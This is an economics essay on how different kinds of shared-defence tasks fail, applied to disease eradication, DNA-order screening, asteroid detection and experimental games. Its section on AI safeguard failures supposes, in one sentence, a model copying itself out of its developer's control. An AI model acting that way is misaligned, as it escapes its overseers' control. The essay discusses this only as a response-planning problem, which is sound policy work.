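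The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was still endemic in about thirty countries and infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. Mass vaccination had eliminated the disease in richer countries, but in crowded places such as India, outbreaks continued even where most people had been vaccinated. The teams therefore began searching for cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. In India, searchers went to more than 100 million households. This approach was feasible because nearly everyone who caught the virus developed a visible rash, no animal carried it, and a single dose of vaccine protected a person for years.

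The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, in October 1977. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

WHO's official history put the cost of the intensified smallpox campaign at about $300 million, of which international donors supplied roughly $100 million and the endemic countries the rest. It estimated the savings at more than $1 billion a year. Some $350 million of that went to industrialized countries, mainly because they could stop vaccinating, so they could have paid the entire bill and recovered it within a year. They contributed a third or less, and the endemic countries, which gained even more, paid the rest. The industrialized countries did help the endemic ones, but much less than their own interest would have justified.

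### Polio's last two countries

Polio is harder to eradicate because most infections cause no paralysis. The virus can circulate for months in a place with no visible cases, and searching for patients misses most of the people who spread it. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also regain its strength and spread where too few children are vaccinated.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), which WHO, Rotary International and others formed in 1988, has cut the number of children paralyzed by polio by 99%. Wild virus is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. By October 25, 2026, Afghanistan had confirmed 42 cases that year, compared with 21 in all of 2025, and Pakistan had confirmed seven, according to a WHO bulletin cited in ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). Pakistan's count had reached 12 by December 4, according to Arab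 News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026).

| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 |
| 2026 | 42 (to late October) | 12 (to early December) |

Pakistan's count has fallen by more than half, but the two countries together have already passed last year's total of 52. Progress in one country can't make up for a gap in the other.

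The most likely explanation for the Afghan rise is that the Taliban stopped vaccinators from going house to house in the autumn of 2024. Families now have to bring their children to mosques and other fixed sites. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) gives only two cases for 2022 and six for 2023. Kamal Shah, a former UNICEF communications officer, told VOA that many families cannot make the trip. He also blamed malnutrition and a shortage of female vaccinators. The timing fits the ban only loosely, since cases fell slightly in its first full year before doubling. Afghan health authorities blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Cases are falling in Pakistan, so infections brought from there seem unlikely to explain the Afghan rise. But children in returnee families are more likely to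 miss vaccination, so the returns may well have widened the vaccination gap.

The weakest link is often smaller than a country. Of Pakistan's 12 cases, 10 were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, where two districts, Bannu and Khyber, had four each. Security restrictions have kept vaccination teams from reaching some children in Bannu, and militants attack vaccinators and their guards. In November gunmen killed two police officers who were protecting a team. The national government wants to eradicate the disease and planned to reach more than 45 million children in December. But it does not fully control its territory, unlike Hirshleifer's islanders, who each control their own stretch of coast.

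Outsiders have paid for much of this work. Rotary's president said the organization had contributed more than $3 billion to the global effort, including more than $500 million for Pakistan, according to UA.News' *Pakistan records seven wild poliovirus cases since start of 2026* (2026). Governments and the Gates Foundation have given billions more. According to EMPHNET's *GPEI Releases 2026 Action Plan*, GPEI's plan for 2026 directs money to the highest-risk parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, as the theory of shoring up recommends.

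GPEI's budget gives a rough figure for the cost of a holdout. It was $4.8 billion for 2022 through 2026, or nearly $1 billion a year. If one country delays eradication by a year, the rest of the world spends up to that much again. Divided among the 12.8 million Afghan children whom the Taliban aimed to vaccinate in November, that is about $75 per child per year. On these figures, donors should be willing to pay far more than the price of a few drops of vaccine to reach each child. But the Taliban have already accepted the vaccine. Donors lack permission to vaccinate door to door, and it is not obvious that money can buy it.

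WHO declared the international spread of polio a public health emergency on May 5, 2014, and the declaration was still in force more than twelve years later. After its meeting of September 30, 2026, the emergency committee revised the polio status of 21 countries and territories, including Australia and Israel, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio*. Some outbreaks come from strains descended from the vaccine. By late November, GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) listed 27 such cases in South Sudan for the year. Weak local vaccination causes those outbreaks, so ending wild polio in Afghanistan would not end them, but it would allow the world to begin planning to withdraw the oral vaccine that gives rise to them.

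### When the contribution is to refrain

Protection against some threats depends only on every actor refraining from some act, such as releasing an engineered virus. These also seem to be weakest-link tasks, because the least restrained actor determines the outcome. If 100 actors each refrain with probability 0.99, independently, all of them refrain only 37% of the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used this kind of arithmetic as part of a case for central enforcement.

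Screening synthetic DNA is a useful test case. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. A careful company compares each order with a database of such sequences, checks who the customer is, and refuses suspicious orders. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that have agreed to screen, has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

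Covering 80% of firms gives less than 80% protection against a buyer who keeps trying. Suppose that member firms refuse every dangerous order, that the other firms refuse none, and that a malicious buyer approaches firms at random. The buyer fails 80% of the time with one attempt, 51% with three, and 11% with ten. The task behaves like summation against a buyer who tries once and approaches weakest-link against a persistent one, even if the buyer doesn't deliberately seek out the laxest seller.

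If firms report the orders they refuse, and each report leads to an investigation that stops the buyer one time in four, protection against ten attempts rises from 11% to about 50%, because every careful firm the buyer tries is another chance to catch him. A firm that refuses an order without reporting it therefore does much less to protect others. The consortium's figure also measures membership, which doesn't guarantee performance. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 providers had filled test orders that the researchers thought they should have caught.

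At the start of 2026, most of the rules were voluntary or unfinished. The United States had published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. A 2024 framework would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 an executive order told the government to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the government missed that deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers in December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act that still needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

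One would expect this patchwork from the incentives, which are quite different from those on Anarchia, where owners want to match their neighbors. A company that stops screening saves money and may win the customers whom other companies turn away, and it bears only a tiny share of the harm if something goes wrong. In Varian's terms, its v is smaller than its c, so it prefers zero effort no matter how much the others do.

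In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett avoids the problem by treating mutual restraint, such as agreements not to test nuclear weapons, as a separate category from weakest links, with its own chapter. The temptation to cheat is one reason to separate them. Another is that A can build C's dike but cannot refrain on C's behalf, and can only pay C to refrain or force it to. Restraint is also harder to observe than a dike. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and went on to run an enormous secret program.

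DNA screening falls between the two categories. The checking is ordinary effort that others can supply. Nonprofit groups already offer free screening software, which reduces a small company's cost just as A's labor reduces C's. But only the company itself can refuse to ship the order. So it seems right to keep the weakest-link rule for abstention as a description of how the outcome depends on the parties, but to drop the prediction that the parties will want to match one another.

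### Standards, liability, inspection and aid

The obvious remedy is a minimum standard, which in the example would require everyone to build to 2.01, the level of the best plan. A standard also helps equals who distrust one another, because they then know which of the many equilibria to expect. But a standard above 1.39 costs C more than C gains from it, so a government can impose one on citizens more easily than a treaty can impose one on states.

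Varian considers how liability could enforce the standard. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a level of due care. If the defense fails, anyone who fell short of that level pays the others' losses, and anyone who met it pays nothing. Suppose the standard is 2.01 and A and B meet it. Below the standard, C in effect bears the losses of all three, so another unit of effort costs C 0.25 and is worth 3e^(−X) to it, which is at least 0.40. C therefore builds up to the standard. A and B have lower costs, so they comply as well. Varian admits that many other equilibria remain, but he thinks the legal standard would draw everyone toward the best one.

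Strict liability makes a party pay for a failure however careful it was. It does not work in a weakest-link task, where everyone must contribute, because full compensation leaves the other parties with no reason to. Suppose that C must compensate A and B in full whenever the dike fails. A and B then receive the value of a working dike whether or not it holds, so they stop building, and the ring has two gaps. In a summation task, the same rule can be harmless if it falls on the party with the lowest cost, because the others should contribute nothing anyway.

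Fines that go to a treasury would avoid that problem but could lead to too much protection. If each defender had to pay 2 after a failure, the amount that the other two lose, C would accept any common level of protection up to 91.7%, compared with 86.7% in the best plan. This is because C would count everyone's benefit but only its own cost.

For a threat to civilization, it is better to penalize weak defenses before a disaster than after one, since the courts may not survive it. The United States does this in aviation. Since 1992 it has assessed whether foreign regulators meet international safety standards, and it restricts airlines from countries that fail. The method depends on having something to withhold, such as access to a large market. WHO's emergency recommendations on polio are a milder version, calling for some travelers from infected countries to be vaccinated.

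Penalties of this kind require inspection, which is also useful in itself in weakest-link tasks. In the group of ten equals, each had to be 92% sure of every other before building high, and inspectors can supply that confidence without punishing anyone. Before WHO certified a country free of smallpox, it required at least two years without a case and evidence that the country had been looking for cases. In 1978 it offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a genuine case. Polio inspectors test sewage, which reveals the virus even when nobody is paralyzed. In November, two samples from Pakistan tested positive, one of them from Islamabad, the capital. GPEI's *Technical Advisory Group sets priorities and benchmarks to end polio* (2026) describes an independent panel that also reviews the Afghan and Pakistani plans and sets milestones.

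Aid works best when it adds to the recipient's own effort instead of replacing it. Suppose A offers to raise C's stretch from 1.39 to 2.30 on condition that C first builds to 1.39 itself. B will match 2.30, so protection rises to 90%, higher than in the best plan without help. The payoffs are 0.74 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.55 for C, all better than at 75%. But A's condition isn't credible. If C builds nothing, A still prefers filling the whole gap to letting the sea in, and C knows it. GPEI faces much the same problem in Afghanistan. It could threaten to withdraw its vaccine until the Taliban allow house-to-house visits, but carrying out the threat would paralyze more Afghan children and spread the virus to other countries.

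## Summation and threshold tasks, where contributions add up

Now suppose that A, B and C all work on one wall, whose strength depends on X, the sum of their efforts. Their unit costs are still 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. A unit of effort has the same effect whichever defender supplies it, so each can leave work to the others without opening a gap.

### Who pays for the wall

Each defender wants the total to reach its own sole-provider level (3.00 for A, 2.30 for B and 1.39 for C). If each starts by contributing 1, the total is the 3.00 that A wants, but C's effort costs 0.25 per unit and another unit is worth only 0.05 to C, so C stops contributing. A and B would both like to replace some of the missing unit. But A will bring the total up to 3.00 whatever B adds, and at that level B's effort is worth half of what it costs. So B stops too, and A contributes the full 3.00 alone.

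Protection is 95%, as in the better of the two best-shot equilibria. The equilibrium in which B provides 90% no longer exists. The group would still do best if A continued to 4.09, which would give 98.3% protection.

Under Varian's rule, the sole contributor is the defender with the highest benefit-cost ratio, who may have high costs and a great deal to lose. Suppose that C values success at 10 instead of 1. Its ratio rises to 40, so it does all the work, building to 3.69 at a cost of 0.92. A could build the same wall for 0.18, so C would do better to hire A than to build. A won't build that much unpaid, because at that level another unit is worth only half its cost to A.

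### Larger groups

Suppose the defenders are identical, each with A's unit cost of 0.05. Each wants a total of 3.00, so the group stops at 95% protection whether it has three members or a hundred. Any division of the 3.00 among them is an equilibrium. The total that is best for the group rises with its size, because each unit protects more parties.

| Defenders | Voluntary protection | Best protection | Group's loss from free-riding |
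| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 98.3% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 95% | 99.5% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 95% | 99.95% | 4.7 |

The last column counts one defender's entire stake as 1. A hundred defenders together lose almost five stakes, even though the wall is only as strong as one of them would have built alone.

If unit costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone with a low one. The fourth defender with a unit cost of 0.40, who lowered protection in the weakest-link task, would have no effect here. If the fourth defender's unit cost were 0.02 instead, protection here would rise to 98%, while protection in the weakest-link task would stay the same.

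Liu and Sandler (2024), in *Public goods, group size, and provision aggregation*, use a general formula that includes the usual aggregation rules as special cases, and find that the effect of group size on the supply of a public good depends on the structure of the rule. They also examine how a newcomer affects a group whose members have unequal incomes, and argue that the answer matters for which income transfers could leave everybody better off. Whether large groups are worse at serving their shared interests, as is commonly believed, therefore depends on the kind of task. It may also depend on how people behave, since Isaac et al., in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, found in experiments with groups of 4 to 100 that larger groups do not necessarily do worse.

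### Crowding out

Suppose a foundation pays for one unit of work on the wall, hoping to raise protection from 95% to 98%. A still wants a total of 3.00 units, so it cuts its own effort to 2.00, and the wall is no stronger than before. The foundation has in effect given A 0.05. If B does that unit out of conscience instead, B spends 0.10 to save A 0.05. A stops working once outside help reaches 3.00 units, and only help beyond that makes the wall stronger.

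Crowding out is this complete only because A's wealth has no effect on how much protection it wants. In models where it does, A spends part of its savings on extra protection. In *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations, Sandler (2023) reports that when one country contributes more, others cut back and partly offset the increase, so acting alone usually isn't worthwhile. He also describes a "neutrality" result, in which moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total unchanged because the giver cuts back by as much as the recipient adds. Moving income from a country that contributes nothing to one that contributes raises the total, and everyone gains except the donor.

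Crowding out can also leave the members of a small coalition worse off. Suppose each of the ten identical defenders contributes 0.30, and three of them then agree to maximize their joint payoff. They raise the total to 4.09, and the other seven stop contributing. Each member's protection rises by 3.3 percentage points, worth 0.033, but its costs rise from 0.015 to 0.068, so it is worse off than before. Each outsider gains 0.048. With these numbers, a coalition benefits its own members only if at least five of the ten join.

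### When place matters

In many additive tasks, a unit of effort does more good in one place than in another. The total is then a weighted sum,

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each weight w measures how much that party's effort counts. Sandler's example is the control of an outbreak such as Ebola, where a clinic near the first cases does more than one on another continent. A defender pays c/w for each unit of protection. If A's effort counted only 0.4 as much as B's, protection would cost A 0.125 per unit and B 0.10, so B would become the sole contributor and protection would fall to 90%. Sandler notes that moving income from a country whose efforts accomplish little to one whose efforts accomplish more raises the total and benefits all countries.

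He also expects weighted sums to suffer less from free-riding, since one country's contribution is no longer a perfect substitute for another's. That doesn't follow if the weights are the same for everyone, because they then only change each party's cost, and one party still does everything. It does follow if each party benefits most from its own effort. Acid rain, for example, falls partly on the country that produces the pollution and partly on its neighbors. Suppose two countries have B's unit cost, and each gets the full benefit of its own cleanup and half the benefit of the other's. Each wants 2.30 units of protection, which they reach when each contributes 1.54. If one then does an extra unit of cleanup, the other cuts back by only half a unit.

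### Thresholds

A threshold task yields nothing until contributions reach a set level. Wolfgang Buchholz and Todd Sandler give the example of a grid of tsunami warning sensors, which is of little use until it covers enough of the ocean to show where a wave is heading.

Suppose a grid costs 5 and ten coastal countries would each value a working one at 1. No country will build it alone. In one equilibrium nobody pays, because a contribution buys nothing if no one else contributes. In another, each country pays 0.5, and none can free-ride because withholding its 0.5 would lose it a grid worth 1. Because of the threshold, the countries' problem is trust rather than free-riding, much like that of the dike owners. Refunding contributions if the total falls short helps, since a country then risks nothing by pledging.

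The incentive to free-ride returns when the project doesn't need every country to pay. If the grid costs only 3 and each country pays either 0.5 or nothing, six of the ten countries are enough. There are 210 ways to choose the six, and each country would prefer to be one of the four that don't pay. Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma is the extreme case, in which the project needs only one contributor.

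Cooperation is also fragile when nobody knows where the threshold lies. Suppose the cost of the grid is equally likely to be anything between 4 and 6. The average is still 5, and the ten countries together should pay 6 to be certain of success. But at any total between 4 and 6, a country that withholds 0.1 lowers the chance of success by only five percentage points, so it loses an expected 0.05 and saves 0.1. Below 4, contributions achieve nothing, so the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody pays. If the cost were known to lie between 4.75 and 5.25, withholding 0.1 would lower the chance by 20 points, and cooperation could survive. In this example, cooperation can survive only if the range of uncertainty is no wider than one country's stake.

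### Searching for dangerous asteroids

Deflecting an asteroid takes one capable defender, but finding it in time is closer to a summation task. Surveys photograph the same patch of sky several times a night and look for moving points of light. They send candidates to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearinghouse for such observations, which posts them for observers elsewhere to confirm. According to NASA, the center's records contain about 497 million observations of near-Earth objects.

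A small survey at Piszkéstető in Hungary shows why it helps to have telescopes in different places. According to *NEO and imminent impactor discoveries from Hungary* (2025), it had found 289 near-Earth objects by July 2025. Most were small, and the survey is most sensitive to objects between about 6 and 56 meters across. Its discoveries drop every year from May to July, when nights in Hungary are short. Nights are long in the southern hemisphere during those months, so a telescope there can help fill the gap. Telescopes in different places can also observe when others are blocked by clouds or daylight, and an asteroid that one observatory discovers may need another to follow it. Contributions are therefore partly complementary, which should reduce free-riding.

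How much a telescope contributes depends on where it is. Ground telescopes work poorly in the direction of the Sun, where they must look through twilight near the horizon. *The dynamical structure of the Earth co-orbital region* (2026) examines asteroids that circle the Sun in step with the Earth. Some of these spend most of their time opposite the Sun in the sky and are ideal targets for ground surveys. For the others, a tenth telescope on the ground may be worth much less than a first one in space, which can observe closer to the Sun.

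The search for asteroids more than 1 kilometer across, which could do worldwide damage, is nearly finished. NASA's tally lists 874 found and about 50 left, or about 95% complete. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 88% from a 2023 study. For objects larger than 140 meters, which could devastate a region, NASA's tally lists 11,373 found and about 14,000 left, or 45%. The same 2023 study gives 38%, and *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) cites 47%. The estimates differ partly because astronomers usually judge size from brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look the same as a small pale one. Coverage is much worse for smaller objects. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) puts it at about 10% for those between 45 and 140 meters.

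*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* also estimates that an object larger than 140 meters hits the Earth about once every 11,000 years. If astronomers have found 47% of these objects, the chance that an undiscovered one hits is about 1 in 21,000 per year. Finding 90% would reduce it to about 1 in 110,000. This assumes that undiscovered objects are as likely to hit as known ones, and the paper's simulations suggest that their orbits are similar.

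The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is due to survey the sky for ten years. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) simulates that survey and finds that it would discover about 127,000 near-Earth objects, roughly eight times as many as the most productive project had found by late 2024. Rubin would detect 72% of near-Earth objects larger than 140 meters. If its finds were independent of the existing catalog, the two together would include about 85% of these objects. The combined figure will probably be lower, because bright asteroids in convenient orbits are easy for every survey to find. NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope that will detect the heat of asteroids, should be better at finding dark ones, so it may add more than another optical telescope of the same power.

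The United States has paid for most of this. Congress took an interest after a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, and in 1998 it ordered NASA to look for asteroids larger than a kilometer, according to Astronomy (2025). Astronomers then knew of about 200, some 20% of the total. In 2005 Congress gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of objects above 140 meters, a deadline NASA missed by a wide margin. *Improving the discovery of near-Earth objects with machine-learning methods* (2025) notes that NASA funds major surveys such as the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, and that astronomers expect Rubin and NEO Surveyor to meet the target eventually.

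This looks a lot like the equilibrium in which A pays for nearly everything and stops too early. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it counted only its own expected losses, and losses were proportional to output, it would leave about four times as much risk as the world as a whole would choose. Congress may have had broader motives, but the model predicts this pattern of one main funder and a long delay.

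### Responding when AI safeguards fail

The second case is newer and harder to classify. Several AI companies have published Frontier AI Safety Policies, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to respond when prevention fails. No company has agreed with governments, cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure on who would do what if, for example, a model copied itself out of its developer's control.

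Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Society benefits from a good response, while the costs fall on the companies that have to slow development, restrict a product or keep people on standby. If an emergency team would cost a company $10 million a year and reduce expected harm by $50 million, but only $2 million of that harm would have fallen on the company, it won't hire the team. Mengesha adds that companies gain from moving fast, and that vague plans preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Setting precise triggers is also expensive and risky, because false alarms damage credibility and missed alarms let harm accumulate.

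The argument shows that response capacity is a public good and that companies will probably underinvest in it, but not that the task is additive. The lone provider in the best-shot task also faced concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. A better test is whether a unit of effort from one party can replace a unit from another. Trained investigators, emergency funds and shared records of past incidents more or less pass. Shutting down a model running on a particular cloud provider's machines does not, because only that provider (or someone with authority over it) can do it. A network for sharing warnings is useless with only one member, so it resembles a threshold task.

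According to Mengesha, no single actor has authority in all the relevant areas, and organizations that plan separately may duplicate one another's work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave gaps. A purely additive task would have no such gaps, so only part of the capacity to respond is a summation task, and probably not the part that would fail first.

As a remedy, Mengesha suggests a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would describe possible emergencies, companies and agencies would file their planned responses, and the authority would look for gaps and overlaps. This seems right for a threshold task. Mengesha cites experiments in which cooperation collapsed when people were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay, and knowing what others intend to do removes at least part of the doubt. Disclosure might backfire for the additive part. If one company files a plan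 for a large emergency team, its rivals may conclude that they can manage with smaller ones, just as B and C stop working when they know that A will build to 3.00. The registry would therefore need to reward contributions as well as reveal them. Mengesha suggests rewarding companies for good plans with access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts.

### Matching, assessments, private benefits and liability

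The foundation's gift failed because it gave A free protection without making further protection any cheaper. A matching grant lowers the price of further protection. Suppose a fund adds nine units for each unit that any of the ten identical defenders contributes. A defender who spends 0.05 now gets ten units, so each unit costs it 0.005, and the defenders keep contributing until protection reaches 99.5%, the best level. If they finance the fund equally, each ends up about 0.03 better off than at 95%. But the fund is also a public good, and each defender would like the others to finance it. Matching therefore works best when an outsider pays or when somebody can make the defenders pay.

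Assessed shares work similarly. If the ten agree to pay a tenth each of whatever budget they choose, another unit of protection costs each of them 0.005, and they will all vote for 99.5%. Sandler recommends designing assessments to encourage matching and gives United Nations peacekeeping as an example. A member can still vote for a large budget and then not pay its share. The UN Charter penalizes this only mildly, by taking away the General Assembly vote of a country two years behind on its payments.

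Parties contribute more readily when they gain something for themselves by doing so. If B received a private benefit of 0.06 from each unit of its own effort, its net cost would fall from 0.10 to 0.04. B would replace A as the contributor, and protection would rise from 95% to 96%. The builders of the Rubin Observatory, for example, also wanted to study dark energy and map the Milky Way, and its asteroid discoveries are largely a by-product. Sandler advises deliberately increasing such country-specific benefits. For asteroid surveys, that might mean sharing discoveries with everyone but giving the countries that run telescopes the first chance to study them.

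Liability is simpler under summation than under the other rules. As in the best-shot task, a fine of 2 for failure leads A to 98.3%. Unlike in the weakest-link task, A can pay that money to B and C without doing harm, because they should contribute nothing anyway. Lawyers call the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply the "least-cost avoider". Varian warns that putting all the liability on that party is right only in special circumstances, one of which is purely additive effort. Even then, the result can break down if the compensation exceeds the victims' losses, because they may prefer the wall to fail. A real failure would probably bring many plaintiffs, each asking for as much as possible.

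A negligence rule would also work. A court could require 4.09 of A and nothing of B or C, but it would need to know everyone's costs. For AI failures, the developer of a model is often a plausible least-cost avoider, at least until the model spreads beyond its control. But a serious failure could cause losses far larger than the company's assets, and the threat of a fine it can't pay would not give it enough reason to prepare. Mengesha suggests bonds or insurance that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when one of its own declared triggers occurred. The penalty would then not have to wait for a disaster, but the bond has to be large relative to the cost of acting, and companies would have to post it before anyone knew whether it would be needed.

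## Evidence from experiments and alliances

In theory, free-riding should be rarest in weakest-link tasks and most common in best-shot tasks, with summation in between. Economists test this by giving volunteers real money, letting them contribute to a common project, and combining the contributions by one of the three rules. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tried all three. When players moved in turn, their behavior strongly confirmed the theory under every rule. When they made sealed bids at the same time, they only partly achieved the theoretical ideal, presumably because each had to guess what the others would do. States preparing for an asteroid can watch one another for years, so moving in turn is probably the better analogy for them.

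### Leaving the job to the other player

Prasnikar and Roth (1992) looked more closely at the best-shot rule, using a game that *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) describes in detail. The first of two players chooses how many units to buy, and the second sees that number before choosing. Only the larger purchase counts, but each player pays for their own. The first unit is worth $1.00 to each player, and each further unit is worth five cents less than the one before. Every unit costs $0.82. A player acting alone would stop at four units, because the fifth is worth only $0.80. The first player can exploit this by buying nothing. The second then buys four and earns $0.42, while the first earns $3.70.

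Each subject played ten rounds, always in the same position and against a new opponent in each round. Some knew that both players had the same payoffs, and others knew only their own. By the tenth round, every first player in the fully informed group had learned to buy nothing. The most common outcome in both groups by then was that the first player bought zero and the second bought four, though the less informed players took longer to reach it. Harrison and Hirshleifer had earlier obtained similar results with partly informed players.

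The players thus accepted a nearly ninefold difference in earnings. On the same payoff table, the pair would earn the most with twelve units, $7.56 together instead of $4.12. But whoever bought the twelve would lose $1.14, so nobody does it without being paid. The lone provider therefore stops too early, as the theory predicts.

People don't always accept such lopsided results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Theory predicts that the proposer will take nearly everything, but after ten rounds the most common proposal in the United States was still an even split. Prasnikar and Roth's explanation for the difference was that in the best-shot game, a first player who departs from the prediction by buying a little earns less, since the second player then has no reason to buy anything.

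Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, tested that explanation on 126 students at the University of Wisconsin. The students played 14 rounds in changing pairs, buying units at $0.10 each under one of three versions of the game. Given the incentives, one player should have bought all the units in every version, and the pair would have done best with 17.

| Version | Predicted purchases (first player, second player) | Pairs at the prediction, last five rounds | Average amount of public good, last five rounds |
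| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summation, same time | 9, 0 | 1% | 7.16 |
| Summation, in turn | 0, 8 | 17% | 6.55 |
| Best-shot, in turn | 0, 8 | 61% | 7.33 |

Departures from the prediction were unprofitable in all three versions, so Prasnikar and Roth's explanation can't account for the difference. Andreoni and colleagues argue that people depart from a selfish but unequal outcome when some alternative is both more equal and better for the worse-off player. Summation offers many such alternatives because every unit the first player buys reduces what the second needs to buy, whereas under best-shot a small purchase by the first player is wasted. This suggests that a state that ends up defending the planet from asteroids alone may resent it less than a state that pays for most of an army that others could easily help fund.

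The table also shows that in the simultaneous summation game, the two players bought almost equal amounts on average, but together they bought less than half of the optimal amount.

In larger summation games, contributions tend to fall as players gain experience. Isaac, McCue and Plott (1985) mostly used groups of ten in which a unit cost $1.30 and was worth at most $0.44 to any one member, so nobody gained by contributing. The best total for the group was 23 or 24 units. In the first round the groups bought 8.8 units on average, far above the free-riding prediction of zero, and got about half of the possible gain. By the fifth round they bought only 2.1 units, close to the prediction, and got 9% of the possible gain.

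### Fifteen people and a minimum

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) built the standard test of the weakest-link rule. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. His payoff in dollars is

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (his own number).

If everybody picks 7, each gets $1.30, and if everybody picks 1, each gets $0.70. Any common number is a Nash equilibrium, as with the dike heights. Compared with picking 1, picking 7 gains 60 cents if all the others pick 7 and loses 60 cents if even one of them picks 1. If everybody considers only those two choices, picking 7 is worthwhile with a single partner when a player is at least 50% sure that the partner will pick 7. With 14 others, he needs to be about 95% sure of each, for the same reason as the dike owners.

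The experimenters put 107 students into seven groups of 14 to 16, and after each round told them only the lowest number picked in their group. In the first round about 31% picked 7, but no group's minimum was above 4. By the tenth round 72% picked 1, and the minimum was 1 in every group. Pairs who stayed together did far better, and most settled at 7. When partners changed every round, choices didn't settle at either 1 or 7.

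The large groups fell to the lowest number because choosing a high one was costly if anyone else chose low. When the experimenters removed this cost, nearly everyone soon picked 7, the highest number. The groups fell again once the cost returned, so their earlier success had not taught them to trust one another.

Later experimenters found several ways to keep effort high:

- Brandts and Cooper (2006) let groups slide into low effort and then raised the reward for coordinating. Effort recovered, and a large raise worked no better than a small one. Much of the improvement survived when they cut the reward again.
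- In a second study (2007), they let a manager send messages to the group. Talking worked better than paying, and the best messages simply asked for high effort and pointed out that everyone would gain.
- Weber (2006) started with pairs and added members one by one, making sure that each newcomer knew the group's record. Some of these groups were still coordinating well at 12 members, a size at which groups formed all at once failed.
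- Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) let players choose whom to play with. Even large groups then reached full efficiency, because members could shut out anyone who chose a low number.

Having someone go first helps less than Varian's argument about building in sequence suggests. In experiments where a leader chose before the rest, efficiency rose in a significant number of groups but stayed low in most, and it made no difference whether the leader had volunteered or been picked at random. The followers could see the leader's choice but still had to trust one another, whereas in Varian's model everyone moves in sequence and is sure that the next player will respond sensibly.

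Weber's method looks more useful than exclusion for civilizational tasks, because a treaty can begin with a few reliable members and admit others later. Players who can leave a careless partner have something like Brooks's inner dike, but a country cannot protect itself in this way from a virus that is still circulating elsewhere.

### An unknown threshold

Unlike Van Huyck's players, who knew exactly how their payoffs depended on the minimum, real defenders often don't know how strong their defense has to be. Carlsson, Ek and Lange studied this uncertainty with 580 students in Vienna in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (2024). The experiment first appeared in a working paper, *All It Takes Is One* (2021).

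The students played in groups of ten, and each had 20 tokens. The first ten tokens cost a student €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €0.50 each. Each contributed token paid every member €0.05, which was less than it cost the contributor, but each member lost €15 if the group missed its threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to reach the threshold, which was 15 tokens in one version and equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20 in another. Under summation, the group's total had to reach 150 tokens in the first version and some number between 100 and 200 in the second.

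They played twice, in different groups, and learned nothing about the first round until the end. Before the second round, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution of his own, and everyone in the group saw the pledges, which were not binding. The figures are average chances of reaching the threshold:

| Rule and threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
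| Weakest-link, known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest-link, uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Summation, known | 30% | 60% |
| Summation, uncertain | 37% | 50% |

The weakest-link groups collapsed but the summation groups did not, although theory suggests the opposite. Under summation with a wide range of possible thresholds, the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, for the same reason as in the tsunami sensor example. Under the weakest-link rule, each member still has a large effect on the outcome, so the cooperative equilibria remain.

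A few people caused the collapse. Average contributions hardly changed when the threshold became uncertain, but 5% of the students in the weakest-link version gave nothing. A group of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and 40% of the groups were certain to fail because somebody had contributed less than the lowest possible threshold. A group of a hundred would have less than a 1% chance of including no such person. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds helped, and when the weakest-link threshold lay between 14 and 16, the average chance of success with pledges was 46%.

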